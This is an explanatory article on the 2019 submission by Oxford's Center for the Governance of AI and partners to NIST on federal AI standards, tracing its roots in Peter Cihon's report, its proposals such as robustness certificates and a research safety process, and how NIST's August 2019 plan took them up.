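# The Future of Humanity Institute's 2019 submission to NIST on AI standards

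## The 2019 executive order and the case for international AI standards

On June 6, 2019, the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), sent the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a set of comments titled *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan*. The Future of Life Institute, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and two researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence joined the submission. The signatories advised NIST on how the government should take part in writing technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and asked it to favour international standards and safety research.

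Much of the submission's reasoning came from a technical report that Peter Cihon, a research affiliate of the centre, had published two months earlier. Understanding that reasoning requires some background on how standards are developed and what the US government wanted from them in 2019.

### Who writes standards

A technical standard is a written rule or specification for common and repeated use, such as the format of a JPEG file or the dimensions of a shipping container. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), the plan that came out of the consultation, uses an international definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Standards can also cover how an organisation works, such as how a factory checks quality or how a company protects its data. Most are voluntary.

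The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on information technology since 1987. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, reported that it had produced some 3,000 standards. In October 2017 the two bodies set up an AI subcommittee, SC 42. National standards bodies appoint the experts who draft its texts, so a researcher who wants a say normally starts by joining their country's "mirror committee" for SC 42. Any US national whom the standards materially affect can join the American committee for a fee of several hundred to several thousand dollars a year.

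The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional association behind the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, was the other body working on AI standards in 2019. In 2016 it had begun the P7000 series, a set of projects on the ethics of autonomous systems. Joining one of the P7000 working groups required little more than sending an email.

In the United States, private firms lead the development of standards and federal agencies take part. Circular A-119, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), governs how agencies do so. The revision that applied in 2019 told agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" in their regulations and purchases instead of writing their own, unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical (OMB, 2016). An agency that uses its own standards instead must explain why in a report filed through NIST. To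 count as a consensus body, a standards organisation must be open to interested parties, prevent any single interest from dominating, follow due process, hear appeals and reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. OMB also told agencies to prefer performance standards, which specify the result but not the method, over prescriptive ones, which specify materials or designs.

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on February 11, 2019. In section 6(d) of the order, which appears as the Federal Register's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 180 days to issue a plan for federal engagement in AI standards "in support of reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". The plan had to be consistent with Circular A-119 and to contain:

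- the government's priority needs for standards in developing and deploying AI;
- the standards bodies that agencies should seek to join, with the goal of US technical leadership;
- the opportunities for US leadership in AI standards, and the obstacles to it.

The order also required consultation with companies, academics and non-governmental groups. NIST published a request for information on May 1, and the Future of Humanity Institute responded five weeks later.

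The order's stated reasons were mostly national. Standards should help new industries form, protect against attacks by malicious actors and build public confidence, and US policy abroad should open markets for American AI companies while protecting the country's technological advantage. Cihon also wanted international standards, but for a different reason.

### Why standards, and which kind

Cihon started from competition between states. Governments want to attract AI companies, and lighter regulation is one way to do so, so each government has a reason to regulate developers a little less strictly than its neighbours do. Cihon thought the damage could range from biased systems to threats to human existence. In a footnote, he conceded that researchers seldom observe such races to the bottom, because policies and corporate investments are slow to move. He predicted that the stakes in AI make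 this inertia less likely, but gave no example to support this.

A new treaty organisation, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would be one way to address a problem that crosses borders. Cihon allowed that such a body might suit AI well but set the idea aside because standards bodies already exist, they have long practice in getting experts to agree on a text, and a later agency could take over their standards.

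Standards differ in the help they need. Cihon sorted them by whether firms have a reason to follow them voluntarily and whether they govern a product or a way of working.

| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network standard** | Wi-Fi connection protocols (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| **Enforced standard** | CE safety marking for goods sold in the European Economic Area | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

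A network standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A phone that can call every other phone is more useful than one that can call only its own model, so nobody has to police the standard once it exists. With an enforced standard, the firm bears the expense of complying while other people benefit, as when a factory cuts its pollution. Each firm would rather leave that expense to others, so the standard holds only if an outside party, such as a regulator, customer or auditor, makes compliance worthwhile.

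Cihon compared this second situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The report has no figures for this, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose there are two AI labs, and each lowers its own payoff by 2 if it follows a safety process and lowers the other's payoff by 3 if it doesn't.

| Payoff to a lab | The other lab complies | The other lab skips the process |
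|---|---|---|
| **It complies** | −2 | −5 |
| **It skips the process** | 0 | −3 |

In either column, a lab does better by 2 if it skips. Both labs therefore skip and end at −3, although both would have ended at −2 had they complied. If only compliers receive a reward of 2.5, the top row becomes 0.5 and −2.5, and complying is the better choice in both columns. Any reward above 2 has this effect. The harm to the other lab doesn't affect the choice, since skipping would still save a lab 2 even if it harmed the other by 300 instead of 3. Labs can therefore ignore a standard that would prevent great harm. To change their choice, the reward has to exceed only what a lab loses by complying, which may be much less than the damage compliance prevents.

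The reward also has to go to the labs that meet the standard, so somebody must check which ones do. Auditors do this for ISO 14001, and the certificate they issue improves a company's reputation, including with environmental regulators.

This is why Cihon did not expect a safety standard for basic AI research to arise from the market alone. It would be an enforced process standard, and the further a standard is from anything people buy and sell, the harder it is to find someone who will reward compliance. Customers and regulators can insist that a carmaker's software be safe, but an unpublished experiment inside a lab has no customer. The nearest precedents Cihon found were the "functional safety" standards used for cars and the control systems of nuclear plants, which guide engineers in assessing risks and reducing them to a tolerable level. Those standards apply to the engineering of products,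 and Cihon found no precedent for standards on fundamental research.

The work under way in January 2019 fits this expectation. Of the 17 AI projects at SC 42 and IEEE that Cihon sorted into the four categories, 12 were network standards, such as those for terminology and machine-readable privacy terms. None set safety rules for basic research. Cihon described the ISO and IEC work as mainly about market efficiency and the IEEE work as mainly about ethics. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still cited this description. The labs that worried most about risk were largely absent. Among leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American mirror committee, and none sat on the British one.

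### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

Cihon's case depends on voluntary standards gaining force from other sources. The strongest of these, on paper, is the World Trade Organization's (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement). Under Article 2.4, which OMB quotes in the circular, a country that regulates a product must base its rule on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving the country's legitimate aim. *Technical barriers to trade*, the WTO's public summary of the treaty, describes this more mildly, as something the agreement "strongly encourages" members to do. According to Cihon, the duty also covers rules already in force, so a new international standard can expose an old national law to challenge.

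The treaty is of little use for the research standard that Cihon cared most about, because it covers products and the processes that affect them, not the conduct of basic research. OMB notes that it also excludes services and government procurement, and legal scholars disagree on whether software with no physical form counts as a product. A country may deviate for urgent reasons of safety or national security, and it may choose not to regulate. Cihon added that members had successfully resolved few disputes under the agreement, so even where it applies, the threat of a case may not deter countries much.

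National law is a second route. Brazil, China, India, Singapore, South Korea and other countries refer to international standards in their regulations, and a standard becomes compulsory once a regulation requires it. Governments can also use standards when they buy goods and services. Public buyers in the European Union must draw on European or international standards where these exist, and project managers at the US Department of Defense write standards into their requests for proposals and later judge contractors against them. Procurement has an advantage over the trade treaty because a buyer can set conditions on how a supplier works as well as on what it delivers.

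Multinational firms spread standards in much the same way, by requiring their suppliers to meet them. A multinational that must meet a standard in one large market may also find it cheaper to meet it everywhere, and it then wants other governments to hold its local competitors to the same standard. Cihon gives the example of DuPont, an American chemical company that lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States had regulated them. Since many leading AI labs belong to multinationals, Cihon expected similar pressure if one big country wrote an AI standard into law. Firms have a further incentive to adopt standards because compliance can protect them in lawsuits and lower their insurance premiums.

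Cihon cited two standards as evidence that international standards work. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certifying a single facility can cost more than $100,000. ISO 27001, on information security, had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries, and cloud providers including Amazon and Alibaba had adopted ISO's data security standards.

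Of the two figures, the one for ISO 14001 is better evidence of whether labs would accept a burden for the sake of others. Cihon classed ISO 27001 as a network standard, which firms adopt because it makes them more competitive, so its spread is weak evidence of this. The ISO 14001 figure does show that firms around the world pay to meet an enforced standard. But certification only means that a company manages its environmental impact in a certain way, so the number of certificates does not measure how much pollution fell. Cihon acknowledged that ISO 14001 had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems, and he thought expectations for AI should be equally modest.

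### Trust between rivals

Cihon also thought that writing and adopting standards together could help competing labs and states trust one another, and he described several ways this might happen.

In a standards committee, opponents meet and have to put their objections in technical terms. They may at first agree only on a definition or a method of measurement, but later agreements can build on it. The precedent is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a framework treaty that led to the Montreal Protocol and its enforceable limits. Standards might also reduce the distrust that secrecy creates between labs. Labs that know nothing of each other's precautions will tend to fear the worst, yet publishing everything about an advanced system could itself be dangerous. A lab that publicly commits to a known safety standard gives others some information about its practices without disclosing the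 system.

That last idea works only if outsiders can believe the commitment, so it again depends on auditing. Cihon likewise found it unclear whether anyone independent would verify the results of an IEEE certification programme for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias.

Rivals may also compete within standards committees. Cihon discussed the standards for 5G mobile networks as an example. One estimate gave the American firm Qualcomm about 15 percent of the relevant patents and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, about 10 percent. Whoever owns patents that a standard requires can earn a great deal. When the US government blocked a foreign takeover of Qualcomm, it said it was worried that the deal "would leave an opening for China to expand its influence" over 5G. Cihon argued that AI standards were not yet so political and that researchers should get involved before they became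 so. There was some ground for hope in 2019, because a Chinese government institute had recommended the year before that China help write universal standards for AI safety. But Trump's order, which referred to strategic competitors, suggests that AI standards had already started to become political.

Another worry is that standards could speed up AI development at the expense of safety. Common standards make technology cheaper to build and sell, which attracts investment, and that investment could intensify a race in which labs cut corners on safety. Cihon accepted that standards bring savings and investment, but replied that they can also require safety practices and build trust, and that the efficiency gains were coming regardless because the committees were already at work. The second reply seems stronger to me, and it makes a fair case for taking part. The first is weaker because, by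 Cihon's own account, standards that speed up development spread by themselves, while those that would restrain it need outside enforcement that nobody had yet arranged. The world could therefore have the standards that speed up development for some years before it had the ones that restrain it.

### Two prototypes and four recommendations

Cihon sketched two standards that the AI community might write. The first is a process standard for safe research. It could begin as a checklist on which researchers would record, before starting work, a precise specification of what the system should do, the measures they had taken to make it robust, and their methods for checking that it behaves as intended. A fuller version would be a family of standards. One would define high-risk projects or several tiers of risk, another would list the precautions for each tier, and others would cover certification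 and monitoring. An outside body would certify the labs and might verify compliance by monitoring their large-scale use of computing hardware in real time. Cihon acknowledged that such enforcement might be novel.

The second prototype is a common measure of what AI systems can do. Researchers in 2019 had benchmarks for particular tasks, such as ImageNet for recognising images and GLUE, which combined nine tests of language understanding. Cihon wanted to place such tests in a broader framework that every country could use. He compared this to ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which support the Paris climate agreement by giving organisations and auditors a shared way to count emissions. A capability measure could help decide a project's risk tier, and states could refer to it in a treaty. Cihon acknowledged that the measure could not advance faster than the underlying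 science.

The report ends with four recommendations, all of them to labs and researchers and none to a government:

- **Build capacity.** Leading labs should learn how standards bodies operate, either by hiring people who know or by working with outside organisations. They had the money and the technical skill, but lacked up-to-date information and experience of the procedures.
- **Take part.** Researchers should join the committees already at work. Cihon rated SC 42 above IEEE in the long run, because governments cite ISO standards in regulation and he could find no such mandates for IEEE's. The Partnership on AI, a forum that leading AI firms had founded, could become a liaison member of SC 42, able to propose standards and comment on drafts but not to vote. A group could also write a standard on its own first and hand it over later, as Adobe did with the PDF format.
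- **Do more research.** Technical researchers should work out what good AI standards would contain, and others should study how standards spread in practice, a subject on which Cihon had found little.
- **Use standards to change the culture of AI development.** Following a procedure again and again can turn it into a habit. Cihon imagined a software package that asks a researcher about safety risks, and how she means to reduce them, before it lets her train a model.

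## What the submission of June 2019 recommended

The submission responded to a request for information that NIST published in the Federal Register (2019) on May 1, 2019. The request had 18 questions in three groups. Eight were about which AI standards existed or were missing, four were about how the United States could lead in AI standards, and six were about what federal agencies should do. Comments were due on May 31, but several interested parties wanted more time, so NIST extended the deadline to June 10 in a June 4 notice, *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019). NIST logged the submission on June 6, after the original deadline.

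FHI's Center for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) wrote the submission with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Haydn Belfield, two researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. FHI's centre worked on reducing global risks from AI development. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Massachusetts, supported research and initiatives to safeguard life as new technologies arrive. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, at Berkeley, studied future threats to information security, and the Leverhulme Centre was a research group spread across Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

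The document names no authors but lists four contacts, in this order: Peter Cihon, Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, Jessica Cussins Newman of the Berkeley centre, and Belfield. Parts of the text closely follow Cihon's report and cite it, but the document does not show who drafted which parts.

### Why companies' demand is a poor guide

NIST wanted to know how to determine which standards AI needs. The signatories argued that judging by what companies ask for would understate the need for safety standards, because fundamental research is so far from commercial use that few companies will ask for rules on how to do it safely. "Without greater government involvement, this need will not be met," they wrote.

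This is the incentive argument from Cihon's report, applied to how NIST should interpret its evidence. It is a good reason to think that demand is too low, but the signatories did not estimate by how much. Their prediction also goes further than the report. Cihon had written that a safety standard for basic research was unlikely without a concerted effort from the AI community, which leaves open the possibility that labs could develop one themselves.

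The signatories asked for more federal money, data and computing power for research on safety, transparency, security and accuracy, because even a willing committee would need to know what to put in the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a similar point in its own response to NIST, calling standards "the last step in a long process" that starts with foundational research.

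The signatories also told NIST that existing federal policy, under which private firms lead and agencies take part, was adequate. This is in tension with the claim that private demand does not cover safety research. They seem to have thought that the government could fill the gap through research funding and purchasing power, without changing the rules in Circular A-119.

### Five ideas for standards

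The signatories put forward five ideas for standards:

1. certificates for models trained to withstand adversarial inputs;
2. standard levels of explainability;
3. explanations in the vocabulary of a particular field;
4. a safety process for research and development;
5. machine-readable declarations about AI systems.

The document's summary prints the third idea in this list twice and leaves out the fourth, presumably because of a copying error. An official who read only the summary would have missed the one idea aimed directly at the gap in research safety.

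The safety process, with its checklist for researchers and tiers of risk, came almost unchanged from Cihon's first prototype. The signatories added the argument that existing work on safety standards concentrates on making products fail safely, an approach borrowed from industries such as aviation, while the hazards of AI can also appear during research.

The submission suggested a scale of explainability levels that would grade a system on who can understand it (any user, any trained researcher or only its developer), how much of its behaviour the explanation covers and how hard the explanation is to obtain. The scale would also separate explanations of what the algorithm did from rationalisations produced afterwards. This distinction matters because when a model refuses someone a loan, the plausible reason it produces might have had no part in the decision. The submission also suggested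 a shared vocabulary for describing how models behave, which each profession could extend with its own terms. Medicine and finance already had suitable vocabularies, including the Unified Medical Language System of the US National Institutes of Health.

Machine-readable declarations would let a developer, or the AI system itself, state facts in a standard format. A mapping service, for example, would declare that a sponsor had influenced the route it recommended. Other declarations would list the side effects a designer had considered or the safety standards a system met. The signatories did not say who would check the declarations. This is a serious omission for safety declarations, because a lab that skipped the work and falsely declared compliance would still receive any benefits of compliance.

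### What a robustness certificate proves

The certificates rest on the most developed mathematics. An image classifier can fail on a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice. Developers can train it on altered pictures, but that alone gives no guarantee against alterations they didn't try. The signatories wanted to standardise training methods that provide this guarantee, and to combine the mathematical certificate with a certified process.

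One of the two papers they cited for this was Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017). It deals with a model's loss, a number that rises as the model's answers get worse. In use, a model may receive data from a different distribution than its training examples, because conditions have changed or an attacker has tampered with the inputs. Sinha and colleagues measured the gap between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change to the examples that turns one distribution into the other. In their main experiments, they measured the change to an example by the square of the distance it moved, and did not allow its label to change.

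The certificate is an upper bound on the average loss under the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the one that produced the training data:

worst average loss ≤ γρ + average of φ(zᵢ) over the training examples + ε

where φ(zᵢ) = the maximum over z of [ℓ(z) − γc(z, zᵢ)]

Here an attacker replaces the training example zᵢ with another input z. The attacker gains the model's loss on that input, ℓ(z), minus γ times the moving cost c. The last term, ε, accounts for the training examples being only a sample. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ, so a larger t makes it more certain but increases ε.

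This example uses invented numbers and ignores ε. Suppose the average loss on the training data is 0.2, the loss rises by 1 for each unit that an input moves in the worst direction, and ρ is 0.04. If γ is 5, the attacker does best by moving each input by 0.1. The average of φ is then 0.25 and γρ is 0.2, so the bound is 0.45. If γ is 2.5, the average of φ is 0.3 and γρ is 0.1, so the bound is 0.4, the smallest that any γ gives. An attacker can actually raise the average loss to 0.4 by moving every input by 0.2, at an average cost of exactly 0.04.

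The certificate covers only the average loss, which can be 0.4 even if the loss is 10 on one input in 25 and zero on the rest. The sampling term can also be very large for deep networks. Sinha and colleagues left it out of the curves they plotted, and warned that the full bounds "may be too large" for practical use where security is critical. They also offered a version without that term, but its guarantee applies only to a given set of test examples.

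The method also needs a loss that changes smoothly with the input. Many networks use ReLUs, components that make the loss non-smooth, and finding the worst perturbation for these networks is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Even with a smooth loss, the method can compute the bound efficiently only for small perturbations. For smooth networks trained on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, the condition for efficient computation held for 98 percent of the training data, but it failed for more than 10 percent when the researchers allowed larger perturbations. They described their method in that range as a heuristic like any other.

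The signatories wrote that such a certificate would support deployment in situations "far from what has been trained on", but the mathematics they cited covers only small departures from the training data. Elsewhere they were more cautious, writing that certificates could give "some assurance" if properly developed.

Recent research usually certifies individual predictions instead of average loss. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and provably would still classify correctly after any alteration up to a given size. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended one certification method to models with a billion parameters. Among the earlier methods it lists, one from 2025 correctly classified 41.2 percent of unaltered images on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures. Its certified accuracy fell from 29.0 to 12.1 percent as the permitted alterations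 grew. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raised certified accuracy further for one common type of network, in tests that included Tiny-ImageNet.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists a 2020 method with certified accuracies of 45 and 28 percent on the larger ImageNet pictures, at two sizes of alteration. The paper's own method did better. Methods that use diffusion models (a kind of image generator) did better still, but took at least nine times as long.

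These figures are minimums. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes certificates as pessimistic by design, since models withstand more in tests than anyone can prove. For language models, *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) notes that the first formal certificate against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) relied on an assumption that rarely holds in practice. A committee could therefore write a standard today for certifying image classifiers against small alterations, but a general certificate of the kind the signatories hoped for is still a research problem.

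### International standards first

The signatories took leadership on standards to mean supporting technically sound ones that would help trustworthy AI sell around the world. They thought the United States was behind by that measure. It led the world in AI research, but its companies took little part in writing AI standards and its government had no strategy for those standards. NIST had done useful work on tests and benchmarks, particularly for biometrics.

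The signatories mainly advised NIST to put international standards above national ones. Circular A-119 told agencies to consider international standards for the sake of trade, but stated no preference for them. The signatories expected that a preference in NIST's plan would draw leading American labs into the international committees, which would improve the standards and help US companies sell abroad. They asked the government to join the work at SC 42 and IEEE, and an appendix listed projects that officials could follow. SC 42 was still at an early stage, and its standard on concepts and terminology was not due until March 2021.

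The signatories also suggested that the government consider whether to bring disputes at the World Trade Organization against countries that violate the TBT Agreement. They wanted the United States to be willing to write additional standards for safe and ethical AI if an international standard proved "impractical". Circular A-119 defines that term to include standards that are inadequate or inconsistent with an agency's mission.

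These two pieces of advice can conflict, because a country that challenges others for departing from international standards invites the same challenge when it departs from them itself. The treaty excludes procurement, which reduces the conflict by letting an agency set stricter rules for the AI it buys. But a regulation for the whole market would be easier to challenge, and the signatories did not discuss that difference.

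### Five actions for the government

NIST's last question was how the government could make sure that people use the standards once they exist. The signatories proposed five actions, some of which might require new laws or funding from Congress:

1. Create a National Testbed for AI within NIST. It would bring together the agency's scattered groups on robotics, systems engineering, privacy and cybersecurity, and give outside researchers data and computing power for work on measurements and benchmarks. A national laboratory could follow a similar model.
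2. Help American companies and researchers take part in standards bodies, by sharing knowledge of the procedures and by funding academics and start-ups to attend.
3. Signal in the plan that standards will become requirements in future government contracts.
4. Publish plain-language guidance on the possible legal and economic effects of each standard. Compliance may protect a company from liability even where no law says so, and whoever owns patents on a required technique stands to gain.
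5. Help small firms with the cost of complying, through technical assistance or subsidised training, without weakening the standards themselves.

The procurement signal is the only one of the five that would directly reward a developer for doing research safely. The signatories wrote that if the requirements covered research and development as well as finished products, they could "partially address the possible market failure in AI safety". "Partially" seems right, because a contract influences only companies that want to sell to the government, and it has to be worth more to them than the cost of the safety work. In July, the same groups asked NIST to specify that agencies should buy "safe and trustworthy" products, in their comments on its draft plan, *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019).

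The testbed would address the shortage of knowledge by helping committees find out what a safety standard should contain, but it would not give labs a new reason to follow one.

### How the submission differs from Cihon's report

The submission asks the US government to fund some of the learning about standards bodies that Cihon had told labs and researchers to do. The main argument also changed. Cihon's report was about the need for trust between rival states and labs, which the submission mentions only briefly, as in a sentence on global trust and long-term dangers. The submission gives more space to fair competition and market share for American companies.

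The submission probably emphasized the benefits to American companies because it was written for NIST. Trump's order had called for American leadership and open markets, and NIST's questions followed the order. NIST was therefore more likely to be persuaded by an argument that international standards would also help American companies than by one about a global race to the bottom. The two arguments are compatible up to a point, since a company can gain customers from a standard that also makes its rivals safer. But Cihon had warned that standards committees might become arenas for national competition, and a government that joins them to win market share could help bring that about.

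Several of the report's more ambitious ideas are missing from the submission:

- Real-time monitoring of labs' large-scale computing does not appear at all.
- Certification of labs by an outside body is gone too. The signatories mentioned certification in connection with robustness, but did not say who would do it.
- The common measure of AI capabilities has also disappeared, though the proposed testbed would work on benchmarks in general.

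The signatories did not explain these omissions. They wrote that they wanted to highlight their "consensus", so the text may contain only what all of them could support. Monitoring and compulsory checks were also a poor fit for NIST, which is not a regulator. The omission of the capability measure is harder to explain, because measurement is NIST's speciality and the agency was probably better placed to take up this part of the report than any other. Perhaps the signatories left it out because Cihon had linked it to international agreements, which were outside NIST's questions.

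In their advice on trade disputes, the signatories wrote that stronger enforcement of the TBT Agreement would support international standards and the success of American companies. They did not mention two reservations in Cihon's report, that few disputes under the agreement had been resolved successfully and that it could not spread standards for fundamental research. Their advice need not contradict the report, because they asked the government only to evaluate the option, and a poor record of enforcement can be a reason to try harder. Cihon had also noted that, according to some observers, China's national standards in fields such as cloud computing differed from international ones to help domestic firms, and that nobody had challenged this at the WTO. The signatories may have had such cases in mind, but they did not name China in that passage. A successful challenge would have opened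 markets for American products but done nothing for safety in basic research, where the signatories had found the greatest need.

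## What NIST's August 2019 plan took up and left out

NIST received 97 comments on its request for information. Its *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft alongside a bank, car manufacturers, doctors, engineers and private individuals. NIST also held a workshop in Maryland on May 30, 2019. About 215 people attended in person and another 210 followed online. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, presented the opening panel, with speakers from Microsoft, Nvidia and the White House. The Future of Humanity Institute's submission arrived a week after the workshop.

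NIST published a draft plan on July 2, less than four weeks after it logged the submission, and took comments until July 19. It issued the final text on August 9, one day before the deadline in Trump's order.

### Nine areas and four recommendations

NIST chose nine areas in which AI needed standards: terminology, data and knowledge, how people interact with AI systems, metrics, networking, methods of testing and reporting performance, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. It used "trustworthiness" to cover accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security, so safety appears both as a separate area and as part of trustworthiness. NIST found that some standards were already available in every area except trustworthiness, where all were still under development.

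The plan has four recommendations for the federal government:

1. Coordinate agencies' work on standards better, through a Standards Coordinator on an interagency AI subcommittee, and train federal staff for the work.
2. Promote research on how to build trustworthiness into standards.
3. Expand partnerships with the private sector, including work in standards committees, open-source projects, benchmarks and testbeds.
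4. Engage with other countries to advance AI standards "for U.S. economic and national security needs".

NIST also described four levels at which an agency can engage with a standards project. An agency can monitor the work, participate by commenting on drafts, influence it through expertise and relationships, or lead it, for example by running a committee or editing a standard. NIST let each agency choose its level. It suggested lead agencies for some of the tasks but set no budgets or deadlines for them.

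### The requests and the plan compared

| Request in the submission | What NIST put in the plan | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the research that standards depend on | A full recommendation on research | Close |
| Prefer performance standards to prescriptive ones | The same preference | Close |
| Take part in the committees now at work | More participation, "especially at the early stage" | Close |
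| Put the OECD's AI principles into practice | Agreement on principles as a first step, with the OECD's as an example | Partial |
| Support standards for accountability and against bias in government AI | Auditing tools, and a priority for standards that minimise bias | Partial |
| Put international standards above national ones | International engagement, but no ranking | Partial |
| Commit explicitly to work at SC 42 and IEEE | Both in an appendix, with no body singled out | Partial |
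| Create a National Testbed for AI | Support for testbeds in general | Partial |
| Signal that standards will become procurement requirements | Flexibility in choosing standards for procurement | Partial |
| Consider standards for robustness certificates and explainability | Explainability as a subject for research, and a certification tool in a list of software | Partial |
| Help academics and start-ups join standards bodies | Training for federal staff only | None |
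| Consider machine-readable declarations about AI systems | Nothing | None |
| Consider a safety process for research and development | Nothing | None |
| Evaluate the use of trade disputes | A mention of the TBT Agreement as relevant policy | None |
| Explain the effects of standards on liability and patents | Nothing | None |
| Help small firms with the cost of complying | Nothing | None |
| Correct for weak market demand for safety standards | Nothing | None |

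Several of the partial matches are weaker than they look. On procurement, the signatories wanted companies to know in advance that the government would require certain standards, but NIST told agencies to "be flexible in selecting AI standards" because the technology was changing quickly. This is sensible advice for a buyer, but it does little to reward safety work, since a lab that can't predict which standard an agency will ask for has less reason to invest in meeting one. NIST suggested the General Services Administration, the Department of Defense and itself as leads for this item in the July draft, but suggested no leads in the final version.

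The international recommendation also has a different purpose from the submission. NIST wanted officials to champion American priorities abroad, exchange information with "like-minded countries" and track what foreign governments were doing. Cihon's original argument was about trust between rivals, which exchanging information only with friendly countries does little to build. NIST did call global cooperation on AI standards "critical" in a passage added in August, but its reasons were market competition, trade and innovation.

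The draft was slightly closer to the submission in one respect. In it, NIST told agencies to favour standards efforts that let everyone who wanted to take part do so "regardless of resources". This would have supported the signatories' case for helping start-ups and academics to attend. NIST kept the advice in August but deleted "regardless of resources".

### NIST's reasons

NIST did not respond to the submission directly, but it explained some of its general choices. It wrote that standards for safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness, such as explainability and security, were "in their formative stages" and would especially benefit from research. Standards for terminology, data, metrics and performance testing were closer to ready.

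The plan also warned that if a committee writes a standard too early, it may not understand the technology well enough, and the standard can be unfit for its purpose and impede innovation. If the committee waits too long, companies may already have built their systems around something else and be unwilling to switch.

The signatories agreed with NIST that standards needed more research but differed over what to do in the meantime. NIST's warning about premature standards applies better to some of their ideas than to others. A certificate of robustness depends on mathematics that was immature in 2019, while the safety checklist for researchers relies far less on settled science. Fixing a checklist early still carries some risk, because labs could spend their effort on the wrong precautions and then advertise that they comply. But NIST's warning about delay applies to safety too, since labs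 become harder to change once they have settled into their own ways of working. NIST did not discuss how to balance these two risks for safety standards.

The final plan comes closest to addressing standards for fundamental research in a footnote, where NIST wrote that some aspects of AI, such as its mathematical foundations, do not lend themselves to standardisation. That is reasonable, but it does not rule out the signatories' proposal to standardise the precautions that researchers take.

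NIST gave no reason for leaving out the argument about market failure, but one sentence in the plan suggests a different starting point on risk management. NIST wrote that "it is up to system owners and users" to decide which risks to accept, mitigate or avoid, within existing regulations and policies. This works well when the people who take a risk also bear its consequences, but the signatories' argument was about cases where they don't.

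As for SC 42 and IEEE, NIST wrote that the plan "intentionally does not single out any individual" standards organisation. Federal policy lets each agency choose according to its needs, and new organisations were still entering the field. The order had asked NIST to identify the bodies agencies should seek to join, but NIST instead gave criteria for choosing among them, such as openness and consensus decision-making, and an appendix of examples.

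### What other respondents asked for

Some of the matches in the table reflect policy that existed before the consultation, such as the preference for performance standards in Circular A-119. Others reflect requests that several respondents made.

OpenAI (2019) came closest to the submission. It asked NIST to set up an "AI Safety Testbed" with a computing cluster, a small robotics facility and a suite of safety tests open to everyone. One example it gave of a possible test was a set of virtual worlds full of hazards, where a simulated agent has to avoid causing harm while learning a task. Researchers might one day agree on a standard set of these worlds and use them to test an agent before it is used in a factory. OpenAI suspected that developers would have to apply many safety techniques while building a system because adding them afterwards would not be enough, which is close to the signatories'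 case for a safety process in research and development. It also asked for American leadership on international safety standards and more federal funding for safety research.

OpenAI's response supports NIST's view that safety standards were at an early stage. The company wrote that technical experts did not yet agree on what would count as a standard for assuring the safety of an AI system.

Like the signatories, Intel and Microsoft wanted international standards to come first. Intel (2019) recommended that the plan emphasise them over "unique national standards", and argued that this would model American commitments under the TBT Agreement. Where national standards were necessary, such as for public infrastructure, Intel wanted governments to base them on international ones as far as possible. Microsoft read Circular A-119 as telling agencies to consider international standards rather than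 domestic ones. It also advised NIST to work through existing bodies and not become a standards-setting organisation itself. Despite the companies' support, NIST did not rank international standards above national ones.

Arguing for research before standards was also common. CSET had done so, and Intel thought it might be too early to standardise areas where the technology was new or changing quickly. It suggested that NIST bring companies together for research in those areas and submit the results to international committees later.

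Industry disagreed more with the signatories about the role of government. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for more than 65 technology companies, recommended in its *ITI Response to NIST-2019-0001 on Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019) that NIST participate in SC 42, but cautioned the government against designating particular forums for AI standards. It thought industry was better placed to decide which standards to develop and where. It also opposed efforts to speed up the process or win an "AI standards race", and wanted governments to limit mandatory requirements.

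The Center for Data Innovation made a more general case, which NIST quoted at length, that common standards give developers clear guidelines and let everyone else compare systems. A court that must use transparent algorithms, for example, can't easily judge whether a product qualifies until someone has defined transparency and worked out how to measure it. The signatories' proposal for standard levels of explainability would have addressed this problem, but NIST could have found the problem in either response.

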